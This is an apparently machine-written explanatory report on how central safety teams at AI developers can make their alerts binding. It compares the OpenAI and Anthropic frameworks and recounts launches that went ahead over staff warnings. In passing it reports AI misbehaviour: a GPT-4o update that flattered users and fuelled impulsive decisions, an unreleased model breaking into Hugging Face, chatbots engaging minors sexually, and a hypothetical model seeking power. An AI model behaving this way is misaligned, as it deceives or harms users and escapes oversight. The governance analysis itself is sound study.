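# How safety alerts from a central team become binding on product teams inside AI developers

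## What makes a safety alert binding?

Companies that develop large AI models usually have separate teams for building systems and assessing their risks. Product teams, which here include research teams that run models, build, train and ship the systems. A central safety team assesses risk across the whole company and does not own the systems it assesses. When it finds a specific danger in a model, a product or a training run, it sends a warning, called a safety alert, to the team that can fix it. The alert is advisory if the receiving team may decline it on its own authority, and binding if the team must act unless someone outside it grants an exception.

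Staff may find a fault before launch, when acting on it means delaying the launch, or in a running system, which somebody then has to restrict or switch off while people are using it. A warning may also come from a single employee without institutional backing. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, imagines an engineer who believes that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. Unlike a central team, whose job includes reporting its findings, the engineer first has to find someone willing to take up the concern.

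### A chatbot two days from release

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release a health chatbot on Thursday. On Tuesday, a tester on the central team finds that the chatbot sometimes recommends an adult dose of a painkiller when a parent describes a feverish toddler in a certain way.

Under an advisory rule, the tester posts the finding in the launch channel and recommends a delay. The product lead reads it. She thinks the test questions are contrived, and she notes that the chatbot already tells people to consult a doctor and that the announcement has gone out to the press. She may decide to wait, as many people in her position would, but she can launch on Thursday without breaking any rule or replying to the tester.

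Under a binding rule, the tester addresses the alert to the product lead by name. It requires the chatbot to stop giving dosages for children before anyone outside the company can use it, and the lead to reply in writing by noon on Wednesday. If she thinks the alert is mistaken, she can ask an executive who does not run the product to approve the launch anyway, and the executive's name is recorded with the decision. If she makes the fix, the tester reruns the tests. If she hasn't replied by the deadline, the release is taken off Thursday's schedule.

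### The parts of a binding alert

A binding safety alert process has eight parts, and if any one is missing, a launch can get past the alert. Two papers from autumn 2026 argue for most of these parts, but both are proposals, and neither tests its recommendations at a working company. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask who inside an AI company can actually stop something. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) discuss independent evaluators who work inside a developer with the access of an employee, and what the developer owes them in return for their findings.

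A binding alert first needs an issuer with authority. Rosenbacke and colleagues exclude the power to warn, audit or recommend from their definition of control, because none of these halts anything. They want stop authority, the right to halt a launch, a deployment or a training run without the product team's consent. Their model is the rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station holds the rocket, even if the person who gave it can't persuade the others. A tester without this authority can only offer an opinion for the product team to weigh against others.

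The alert also needs a named recipient. Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer make one senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the evaluators' findings and overseeing the response. If an alert goes to a channel with forty members, each can reasonably assume that someone else is handling it.

The alert also needs a required action definite enough that somebody can tell whether it has happened. If the action is "Please look into the medical answers", the product lead can comply without fixing anything. "No doses for children before release" is harder to meet without fixing the problem, and it leaves her engineers free to choose the repair, which they probably understand better than the tester does.

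A deadline for replying to an alert only helps if it falls while the outcome can still change. A reply due in five working days comes too late if the product launches in two. Rosenbacke and colleagues set time limits for every step of escalation, in which an unresolved alert passes to someone with more authority. A concern goes first to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body outside the company. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar process that ends with a government body, for serious concerns that other mechanisms have failed to address. Without time limits, a concern can stay unresolved at any step until after the launch.

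A compulsory reply lets the tester distinguish a refusal from an unread message, so she knows whether to escalate. If the reply is written, it also records what the product lead knew and when. Judging the product lead on that record, Rosenbacke and colleagues would consider a reasonable decision defensible even if it turned out badly, but not a decision to ignore a warning without written reasons. They add that the objection must be recorded before the decision. A record written afterwards will show that people heard the objection, but not whether it could have changed the result.

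Alerts can be wrong, so a binding rule must allow exceptions. An exception is a recorded decision to go ahead despite an alert, with a named person accepting the risk. If nobody can grant one, a single mistaken tester can hold up a harmless product indefinitely, and the company will eventually find a way to ignore testers. Who grants the exception matters more than how much paperwork it requires, because an alert is only advisory if the product lead can grant her own exception.

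Closure means that someone outside the team that did the work confirms that the required action was taken. Suppose the product lead's engineers add a filter, get good answers to six test questions and mark the problem as fixed, but a seventh phrasing still produces the adult dose. Schuett points out that researchers and engineers have strong incentives to deploy quickly, and may play down worrying test results without realizing it.

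The last part is the default, which is what happens if nobody answers. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices move past a level set in advance, and Rosenbacke and colleagues favor this arrangement because people wrote the rule when they were calm. In the chatbot case, the launch is already scheduled, so it goes ahead if nobody answers, unless the rule says otherwise. The default is arguably the part to check first in any company's rules, since all the other parts depend on somebody acting.

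### From advice to obligation

A comply-or-explain alert falls between an advisory alert and a binding one. The receiving team must either act or give written reasons for not acting by a deadline. The three types differ mainly in who may refuse and what happens if the team doesn't respond.

| | Advisory alert | Comply or explain | Binding alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may decline | The product team | The product team, in writing | Only someone outside the team, by a recorded exception |
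| What the product lead owes by Wednesday noon | Nothing | The fix, or her reasons for refusing | The fix, or a request for an exception |
| If she says nothing | The chatbot launches | She has broken the rule, but the chatbot launches | The launch waits |

Charnock and colleagues take a middle position. They let the developer choose which of the evaluators' recommendations to adopt, but say it should publish its choices, a plan for carrying them out, and later reports on progress. The pressure to adopt recommendations comes from the people who read these publications. A comply-or-explain rule inside a company creates less of this pressure, because the only person who reads the explanation may be the tester whose recommendation was rejected.

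A rule can also become less binding without anyone rewriting it. If the executive grants every exception that product leads ask for, the leads will learn to treat binding alerts as advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly regard stop authority that nobody has used or tested as a claim rather than a fact. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone had to stop anything, more informative than the number of stops, and they do not conclude that more stops are better.

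### The right to decide and the view that prevails

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever knows more, who may not be the person with the right to decide.

In their model a superior and a subordinate have to choose among projects whose merits neither of them knows at first. The superior learns the merits with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and each can raise that probability by spending effort. A superior who has informed herself picks the project she likes best, worth B to her. If she has not and the subordinate has, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, since choosing blind could leave her with something worse. His favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number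 between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests agree. Writing g(E) for the cost of her own enquiries, her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

The middle term, (1 − E)·e, is the probability that the executive has the right to decide but the product team makes the decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the executive informs herself about one launch in five and the team knows its product nine times in ten. She will then approve the team's own preference in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, of cases, although she could overrule it in any of them.

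Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority from superiors to subordinates, and several of them apply on the Wednesday before a launch. The superior has too many matters to attend to, or too little time to investigate this one. Having several superiors also weakens intervention if all of them must agree before any can intervene. Safety committees that work by consensus therefore deserve a close look. If a committee must be unanimous to stop the chatbot, the product lead stays in charge, whereas under the launch-pad rule one objection is enough to stop it.

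The model also applies to alerts about running systems. Sometimes a subordinate can start work without approval, and the superior can only halt it later, at a cost. She will then overrule him only if letting him continue would cause a loss greater than the cost of halting the work. The tester's finding therefore has to meet a higher standard on Friday than it did on Wednesday, although the danger to the toddler is the same.

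The executive also cannot count on the product team to inform her. In the model, when interests diverge enough, the subordinate does better by keeping what he knows to himself, because an informed superior might overrule him. A central safety function gives her a second source of information. Aghion and Tirole mention another remedy in a footnote. If one of the projects would do her real harm, and the subordinate can prove what he knows, she can withhold approval until he produces evidence that rules the harmful project out. At AI developers, a safety case can serve this purpose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. The executive does not have to be an expert on painkillers to decline to sign until the product lead shows her the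 test results.

In the model, subordinates who are supervised more closely expect to be overruled, so they put less effort into finding things out. Applied to safety, this would mean that product teams do less checking of their own once a central team can stop them. That is an extrapolation from a theory about choosing profitable projects, and the paper contains no data on warnings.

### Where the central team stands

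Many large companies divide these roles using the Three Lines Model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body. The first line makes the product and owns its risks. The second line consists of specialists who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs. The current text, one of the IIA's *Statements of Position*, dates from July 2026. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the revision kept the core structure.

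*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the model to AI companies, with research and product teams in the first line. The central safety function belongs in the second line, whose role is to "challenge" the first. In the version that the 2026 text replaced, the IIA left responsibility for managing risk with the first line and described second-line roles as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. A company can therefore adopt the model in full and still have only advisory alerts, because any power to stop the chatbot has to come from a separate rule.

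It is unknown whether the model reduces risk. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it works, although he cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries in which 75 per cent of respondents said their organisation followed it. Critics he reviews say that second-line staff are often too close to the people who earn the profits, lack the expertise to challenge them, and may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

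OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which reviews safeguards internally and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for managing catastrophic risks. It is not clear from these titles whether an alert from either would bind a product team, and often it is not clear from the published rules either. Stelling and colleagues assessed the safety frameworks of twelve developers and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as large as pausing development, and that it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

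## Who can stop a launch at the main AI developers?

At OpenAI, the chief executive can launch a model over the objections of the company's safety group. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together, and the written rules don't cover what happens if they disagree. Most launches at either company can go ahead without a board vote, but OpenAI's board can reverse a launch decision, and Anthropic's board must approve one in a particular situation. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Amazon write their own rules, which may work differently.

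### OpenAI: advice that the chief executive may reject

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to launch. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), it did so because an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and because the company had concluded that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the framework's top level of cyber capability. OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewrite by 18 November 2026, so the second version, dated 15 April 2025, is still in force.

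The framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, for cyber capabilities, and for the ability of AI to speed up AI research. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. High models need adequate safeguards before launch, and Critical models also need them during development.

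When a model may have reached the High threshold in biology, for example, OpenAI staff run automated tests, with certain scores set in advance as warning signs, and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a closer study, perhaps with outside experts. Who now does the testing and reporting is in dispute. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

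If the model has crossed the threshold, the SAG also reads a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could contribute to severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend the launch, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited launch. OpenAI wants these proposals to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

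The SAG's recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, who makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster", so it can't hold up a launch by withholding its advice.

The SAG does make the final decision on a few questions. It approves the descriptions of how severe harm might occur, which shape what the tests look for, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. Its chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the SAG can object even when its members disagree. But leadership, whose launches the group reviews, appoints the chair and the members. Members serve one-year terms, so any who want a second term depend on leadership to reappoint them.

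An objection from the SAG is advice to the CEO, but it is close to binding on the product lead, because the recommendation goes to her superiors and she has no authority to decline it. This distinction could disappear, since nothing in the framework prevents the CEO from designating the executive who runs the product to make the decision. The person who wants the launch would then also be the one who accepts its risk.

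The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary". Neither has to approve a launch beforehand, and a recommendation that leadership rejects does not go to them automatically. Leadership has no deadline for answering the SAG and no duty to give it written reasons for a refusal. OpenAI promises to record the SAG's decisions and reasoning, give employees a summary on request, and publish the reasoning behind major launches. Committee members would still need to hear about a dispute before the launch to intervene in time. When a danger develops quickly, the SAG can treat a report as urgent and its chair coordinates with leadership, but this fast track has no deadline either.

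### Rules that bind the chief executive too

Some parts of the framework seem to bind everyone, including the CEO. A model rated High "must" have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. These rules could work like the stock exchange's trading halt.

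That works only if somebody can tell whether the condition holds. A trading halt depends on a price everyone can see, but whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk is a judgement. The SAG makes that judgement first and passes it to leadership as a recommendation, which leadership may reject. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, calls version 2 clearly better than its predecessor but complains that its sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism seems right about who can stop a launch, because a CEO who wanted to proceed could call the safeguards sufficient without openly breaking the rule.

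OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, rated Astra Critical for cyber capability, the first case under the Critical rule. OpenAI said the model required stronger safeguards. In April 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but it rated Astra under the existing version, two weeks after announcing the rewrite. The 2025 framework does not say who must confirm that the safeguards meet the Critical standard before development continues, so leadership presumably decides with the SAG advising, as it does for a launch.

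The newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, adds legal duties without changing who decides. It explains how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It starts from a lower level of harm than the Preparedness Framework, which is concerned with the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document includes the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident.

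If a model's remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI commits not to deploy it until further measures reduce the risk enough. OpenAI also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what might make that justification out of date, so safety staff can later point to a condition that has changed. For details of who decides, however, it refers readers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that gives the decision to the CEO. The main addition is that the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversee these risks for EU purposes.

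OpenAI has also moved some of its checks earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company was still working on a framework to codify this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the post of 18 November, describes three stages for a model: research in sealed-off environments, use by OpenAI's employees, and release outside the company. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next.

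Earlier reviews should make objections easier to accept, because at the research stage no customer is waiting and nobody has announced a date. OpenAI requires a review at each stage, but apparently does not require anyone to take the result to the SAG. It writes only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board's committee.

### Anthropic: two people who must agree

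Anthropic issued five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between February and July 2026. The latest appears to be version 3.4, in effect since 8 July. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary.

Its central document is the Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of all the models that Anthropic has released and some that it uses only internally. The company's experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the method and gaps in the evidence. The report and their comments then go to the CEO and the RSO, who "make the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any resulting plans for development or deployment. The RSO is also responsible for approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions".

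On a natural reading, the chief executive and the RSO must both approve, so the RSO can block a launch by refusing. That would be a veto, which OpenAI's SAG lacks. But Anthropic never states that the RSO can refuse alone. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two, and it doesn't specify who appoints the RSO or who can remove them. It describes the RSO as "a designated member of staff", and staff who oppose a chief executive don't usually prevail. However, the RSO also interprets the policy, so a determined one could claim a wide range of decisions as "relevant".

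The same Anthropic policy has a much clearer rule on outside review. An outside reviewer must examine a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Any one of the RSO, the CEO, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body of trustees separate from management) can decide that the omissions are serious enough to require review. The policy does not say that any one of them can hold back a launch.

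Risk Reports are also not timed to launches. Anthropic publishes them every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. For a comparable advance in a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to do so. These duties require Anthropic to explain a decision, so when a launch falls between two Risk Reports, the safety function's only control over it is the requirement, in one clause of the policy, that the RSO approve it.

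The board and the trust usually learn of a decision after the CEO and the RSO have made it. Both bodies receive the Risk Report and the internal criticism of it, so the executives can't easily hide their own experts' doubts. At least 200 employees also see the full report. However, the policy does not give the board or the trust a period to object before a launch.

The exception covers a model that Anthropic considers dangerous in absolute terms, but whose launch it believes would add little danger because rivals already offer models about as dangerous. If this argument plays a major role in the decision to launch, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. This is the strongest check in the policy because the two executives can no longer decide on their own. But it depends on somebody admitting that the argument played a major role. Executives who wanted to avoid the vote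 could justify the launch by the model's safeguards instead, and the board would read that justification only after the executives had approved it.

OpenAI has a similar rule about competitors, but with different conditions. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm the release and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. The framework doesn't require a special board vote.

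Anthropic's outside reviewers can criticise a decision but can't block it. The trust can request a review and must approve the choice of reviewer. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The review therefore normally begins after the CEO and the RSO have approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing the review before the board and the trust consider the report.

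### What Anthropic no longer promises

Before February 2026, a safety team at Anthropic could cite a firmer limit. Version 2.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now says that under the earlier policy it promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. It separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out on its own from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

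Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It says that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones determine how fast the technology advances, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. The old commitment covered both short and long delays, but Anthropic's argument is strongest for long pauses when rivals are close behind. It is much weaker for a two-week delay to repair a safeguard, which would hardly change who leads the industry.

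Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both limited to models it calls highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if the automation of research has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that it has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

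Most of the hard cases fall between these two. If several companies are close together and one of them is careless, neither promise applies. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. With version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate, and the current policy adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. But this freedom belongs to the people who run the company, and a tester can't use it to make them pause.

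Under the old commitment, a safety team only had to show that a model lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it may also have to persuade two executives that the benefits of going ahead don't justify the risk, because each Risk Report has to explain whether they do. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. A tester who found that a product team had switched off one of these protections could cite that promise.

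### Whether a safety body needs a veto

Rosenbacke and colleagues don't count a power to recommend as control, so by their standard the SAG has no control. Its influence depends on the CEO's willingness to listen. The written rules let the CEO overrule the SAG, and the CEO has the most reason to do so when a launch is worth a great deal of money and the evidence of danger is uncertain.

A serious argument for having a single decision-maker, though, is that everybody knows afterwards whose decision it was. Somebody has to weigh the danger of a launch against what it would achieve, and a committee that could block it by declining to decide would have power without having to answer for the results. Outsiders would blame the committee for a disaster it had let through, but probably not for a useful product that never appeared, so its safest course would be to refuse whenever it had doubts. OpenAI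 doesn't make this argument in the framework, but its remark about the filibuster suggests a similar worry.

The reply supports making one person accountable for each decision to go ahead, but it doesn't show that this person should be able to override an objection. OpenAI could keep the CEO responsible for launches and add a rule that, if the SAG finds the safeguards inadequate, the launch waits until the board has considered the objection. The SAG would have to justify each delay in writing. If it was wrong, the company would lose the time the board took to overrule it. The board can already reverse a decision, but the rule would require it to consider the dispute before the launch, and going ahead despite the objection would require an exception from someone outside management.

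That arrangement has its own problems. Directors have less time than executives and know less about the models, and Aghion and Tirole's theory suggests that such a board will often approve whatever the better-informed side proposes. The SAG's written findings would help by giving the board an account of the danger that did not come from the people who wanted the launch. A company that releases models every few weeks would also need directors who could meet at short notice. Otherwise, executives would soon start asking the SAG to soften its findings to avoid the wait.

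A formal veto could also have little effect. If the CEO chose the people who held it and could replace them every year, those most willing to use it might not keep their positions. Conversely, the SAG has real authority without any formal right if the CEO has never overruled it and would find it embarrassing to start. The written rules can't show how often the SAG's view prevails, but they do settle what happens at OpenAI if the CEO wants to launch, the SAG objects and neither gives way. The launch goes ahead unless the board intervenes.

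Anthropic comes closer to separating the two powers. It could complete the separation by adding two sentences to its policy, one stating that no model launches without the approval of the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and the other that only the board can grant an exception. Currently, an RSO who refused to approve a launch would be relying on an interpretation of the policy while arguing with the chief executive.

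It also matters who can change the rules. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, but leadership decides, as it does for launches. Leadership can therefore amend the framework meant to restrain it, subject to the board's general power to reverse decisions. At Anthropic, the CEO and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. The earlier commitment was still dropped, but the executives could not remove it without the board's approval.

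### Warnings that these rules leave out

The chatbot that recommends an adult dose of painkiller for a toddler would probably not trigger any of these procedures. The poisoning of one child is far below the thresholds in both of OpenAI's frameworks. Anthropic sets no numerical threshold, but describes catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A tester who found the fault could not use these rules to require the SAG or the RSO to consider it.

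OpenAI says its wider safety work addresses many risks below its framework's threshold, and for such risks Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on effects on society. Neither company's framework specifies who could stop a launch over these lesser harms. This is a large gap, because they presumably make up most of what testers find in ordinary products.

OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, not already possible with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The last condition excludes even very large harms that build up over years and could still be corrected. A new danger may also fail to count as measurable because nobody has yet designed a test for it.

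A developer can remove a whole risk category from its framework, as OpenAI did with persuasion. Version 1 set the Critical threshold for persuasion at a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief. OpenAI removed the category in version 2, arguing that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepted that society had to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but denied that this excused OpenAI from tracking it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has since restored part of the subject as harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory, and prefers monitoring after launch to testing beforehand. Staff worried about manipulation can now cite this document, but there is still no agreed threshold at which a launch has to wait.

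Some warnings also fall outside OpenAI's Preparedness Framework because it doesn't cover every deployment. It applies to new deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses, so a product team that builds something new on a model the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) has already reviewed may not need to return to it. The framework does cover significant changes, such as releasing a model's weights or adding major features, if they mean the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. The SAG decides ambiguous cases, but only if someone brings them to its attention.

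### The two companies' rules compared

These are the rules for dangers serious enough to fall under the companies' main frameworks.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main text in force | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
| Who assesses | Staff test the model and its safeguards, and the SAG reviews their reports | Internal experts draft a Risk Report, and colleagues criticise it |
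| Who recommends | The SAG | No separate body |
| Who decides | The CEO or the CEO's designee | The CEO and the RSO together |
| Who else can intervene | The board can reverse a decision | The board and the trust must approve if the case depends heavily on competitors' risks |
| Can the safety function block a launch alone? | No | Perhaps, if the RSO withholds approval, but the policy doesn't state this |
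| If the two sides disagree | The CEO's view prevails unless the board reverses it | No written rule |
| If the safety side gives no answer | The CEO may decide anyway | No deadline or default |
| Who approves changes to the rules | The CEO or designee, on the SAG's advice | The board, in consultation with the trust |

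## What happened when safety staff objected to a launch?

Written rules set out who may overrule an objection, but only real disputes show how people use that power. At least ten relevant cases have become public since 2022. In seven, a company launched a product, or kept working towards a launch, despite a warning or without the safety review the product was supposed to have. In the other three, all from 2026, the company delayed, restricted or cancelled a release.

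Some of these accounts deserve more trust than others. A court can make a company hand over emails that employees never expected to see published, although the opposing lawyers choose which ones to quote. A company's own statement is more believable when it admits a mistake than when it claims credit. Anonymous employees may know things nobody else will reveal, but they often lost the argument they are describing, and readers can't question them.

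### Three early cases

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023. The following month, The New York Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that two of Google's reviewers had recommended against the launch because Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to these sources, the director of their group changed the risk review and removed the recommendation. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks. If the sources are right, the warning was stopped inside the safety function, before any product executive had to reject it.

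Before GPT-4's release, Microsoft tested the model in India without the approval of the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test publicly in 2024. Microsoft at first disputed his account but later confirmed it.

The third case is the first release of GPT-4o, in May 2024. Members of OpenAI's safety team told the Washington Post, whose report Futurism summarised, that the company had compressed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet its launch date. Employees protested that this was too short. One anonymous source said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI's spokesperson denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for employees. An anonymous member of the team that ran the tests said rehearsals had left enough time to complete them,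 but that the team decided afterwards not to work that way again.

The two anonymous sources disagree about whether the testing suffered, but both describe a schedule that left little time to respond to a bad result. OpenAI already had a Preparedness Framework with risk thresholds by then, but thresholds offer less protection if testers have one week to measure against them and the launch date is already fixed.

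### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year later OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained what had gone wrong and was unusually frank that it had overruled a warning.

The fault came partly from a change in training. OpenAI trains its models to produce answers that score well on several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the new signal, combined with other changes that had each looked harmless alone, weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

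Before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model to see how it behaves. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. None of them named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The people deciding whether to launch had these remarks, good scores on the automated tests, and the results of an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI doesn't identify who made the decision. It says only that "we" had to choose whether to withhold the update because of the testers' subjective impressions, and launched it because users responded positively.

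The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night staff changed its standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

OpenAI's review process made no provision for the testers' remarks. Some of its safety evaluations could block a launch, but these mostly dealt with malicious users. The company also tested for hallucination and deception, mainly to track its overall progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and researchers were studying emotional reliance on the model. Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the biggest mistake was putting automated tests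 and A/B results ahead of the testers' judgement.

He is right about this launch, but OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had reservations about a model that then caused no trouble. If they had reservations about most updates, a rule that any reservation stops the launch would have stopped most updates. A better response to a vague warning is a short delay to find out what prompted it. OpenAI expected this update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it, so a few more days of testing would have disappointed almost nobody.

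OpenAI then changed what can block a launch. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour for each launch, and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to hold a model back, even when the only evidence was indirect or a matter of judgement, and even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models earlier. A tester's unease counts for more under the new rule, but OpenAI didn't say in the announcement who approves the behaviour, or what happens if the testers disagree with that person.

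### Meta's companion chatbots and minors

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta over sexual material and propositions that reached children on Facebook and Instagram, and obtained employees' emails and messages through legal discovery. A filing made some of them public on 26 January 2026. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex talking chatbots for minors*, the documents show that safety staff warned that Meta's AI companions, chatbots that play a character for the user, were capable of sexual interactions.

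The warnings reached senior people. Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots* reports that Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, raised his own concern that sexualised conversations could become a dominant use of the chatbots among teenagers and provoke a backlash. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes a message in which one employee said they had "pushed hard" for parental controls that would turn the chatbots off, and that the leaders of the generative AI group had resisted.

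The state alleges that Mark Zuckerberg made the decision and drove the company to reject its safety staff's recommendations. Reuters reported that the documents show him approving minors' access to the companions. According to an internal summary from February 2024, he wanted companions to be less restricted than the safety teams proposed, on a principle of "choice and non-censorship", but still wanted to block sexually explicit conversations for younger teenagers. Messages from the following month suggest that he also opposed parental controls. He wrote none of the disclosed messages himself, and the colleagues who reported his views could have misunderstood him or used his name to win an argument.

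Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the state's portrayal inaccurate and said it relied on selected information, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*. The trial opened on 9 February and dealt with a wider claim, that Meta's platforms let adults reach children for sexual purposes. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026) reports that Meta's lawyer told the jury the company had repeatedly warned the public that harmful content gets past its safeguards. That defence concerns what Meta told parents and doesn't address whether executives should have listened to their own staff.

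The complaint about selection is fair, since a plaintiff has every reason to leave out messages in which executives took advice. But in objecting, Stone didn't dispute that staff proposed tighter limits than Meta adopted, and the February summary describes that disagreement directly. Unlike OpenAI's testers, Meta's staff had named both the danger and a remedy, but their warning failed because, according to these documents, the chief executive disagreed with it.

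### Grok's sexual content

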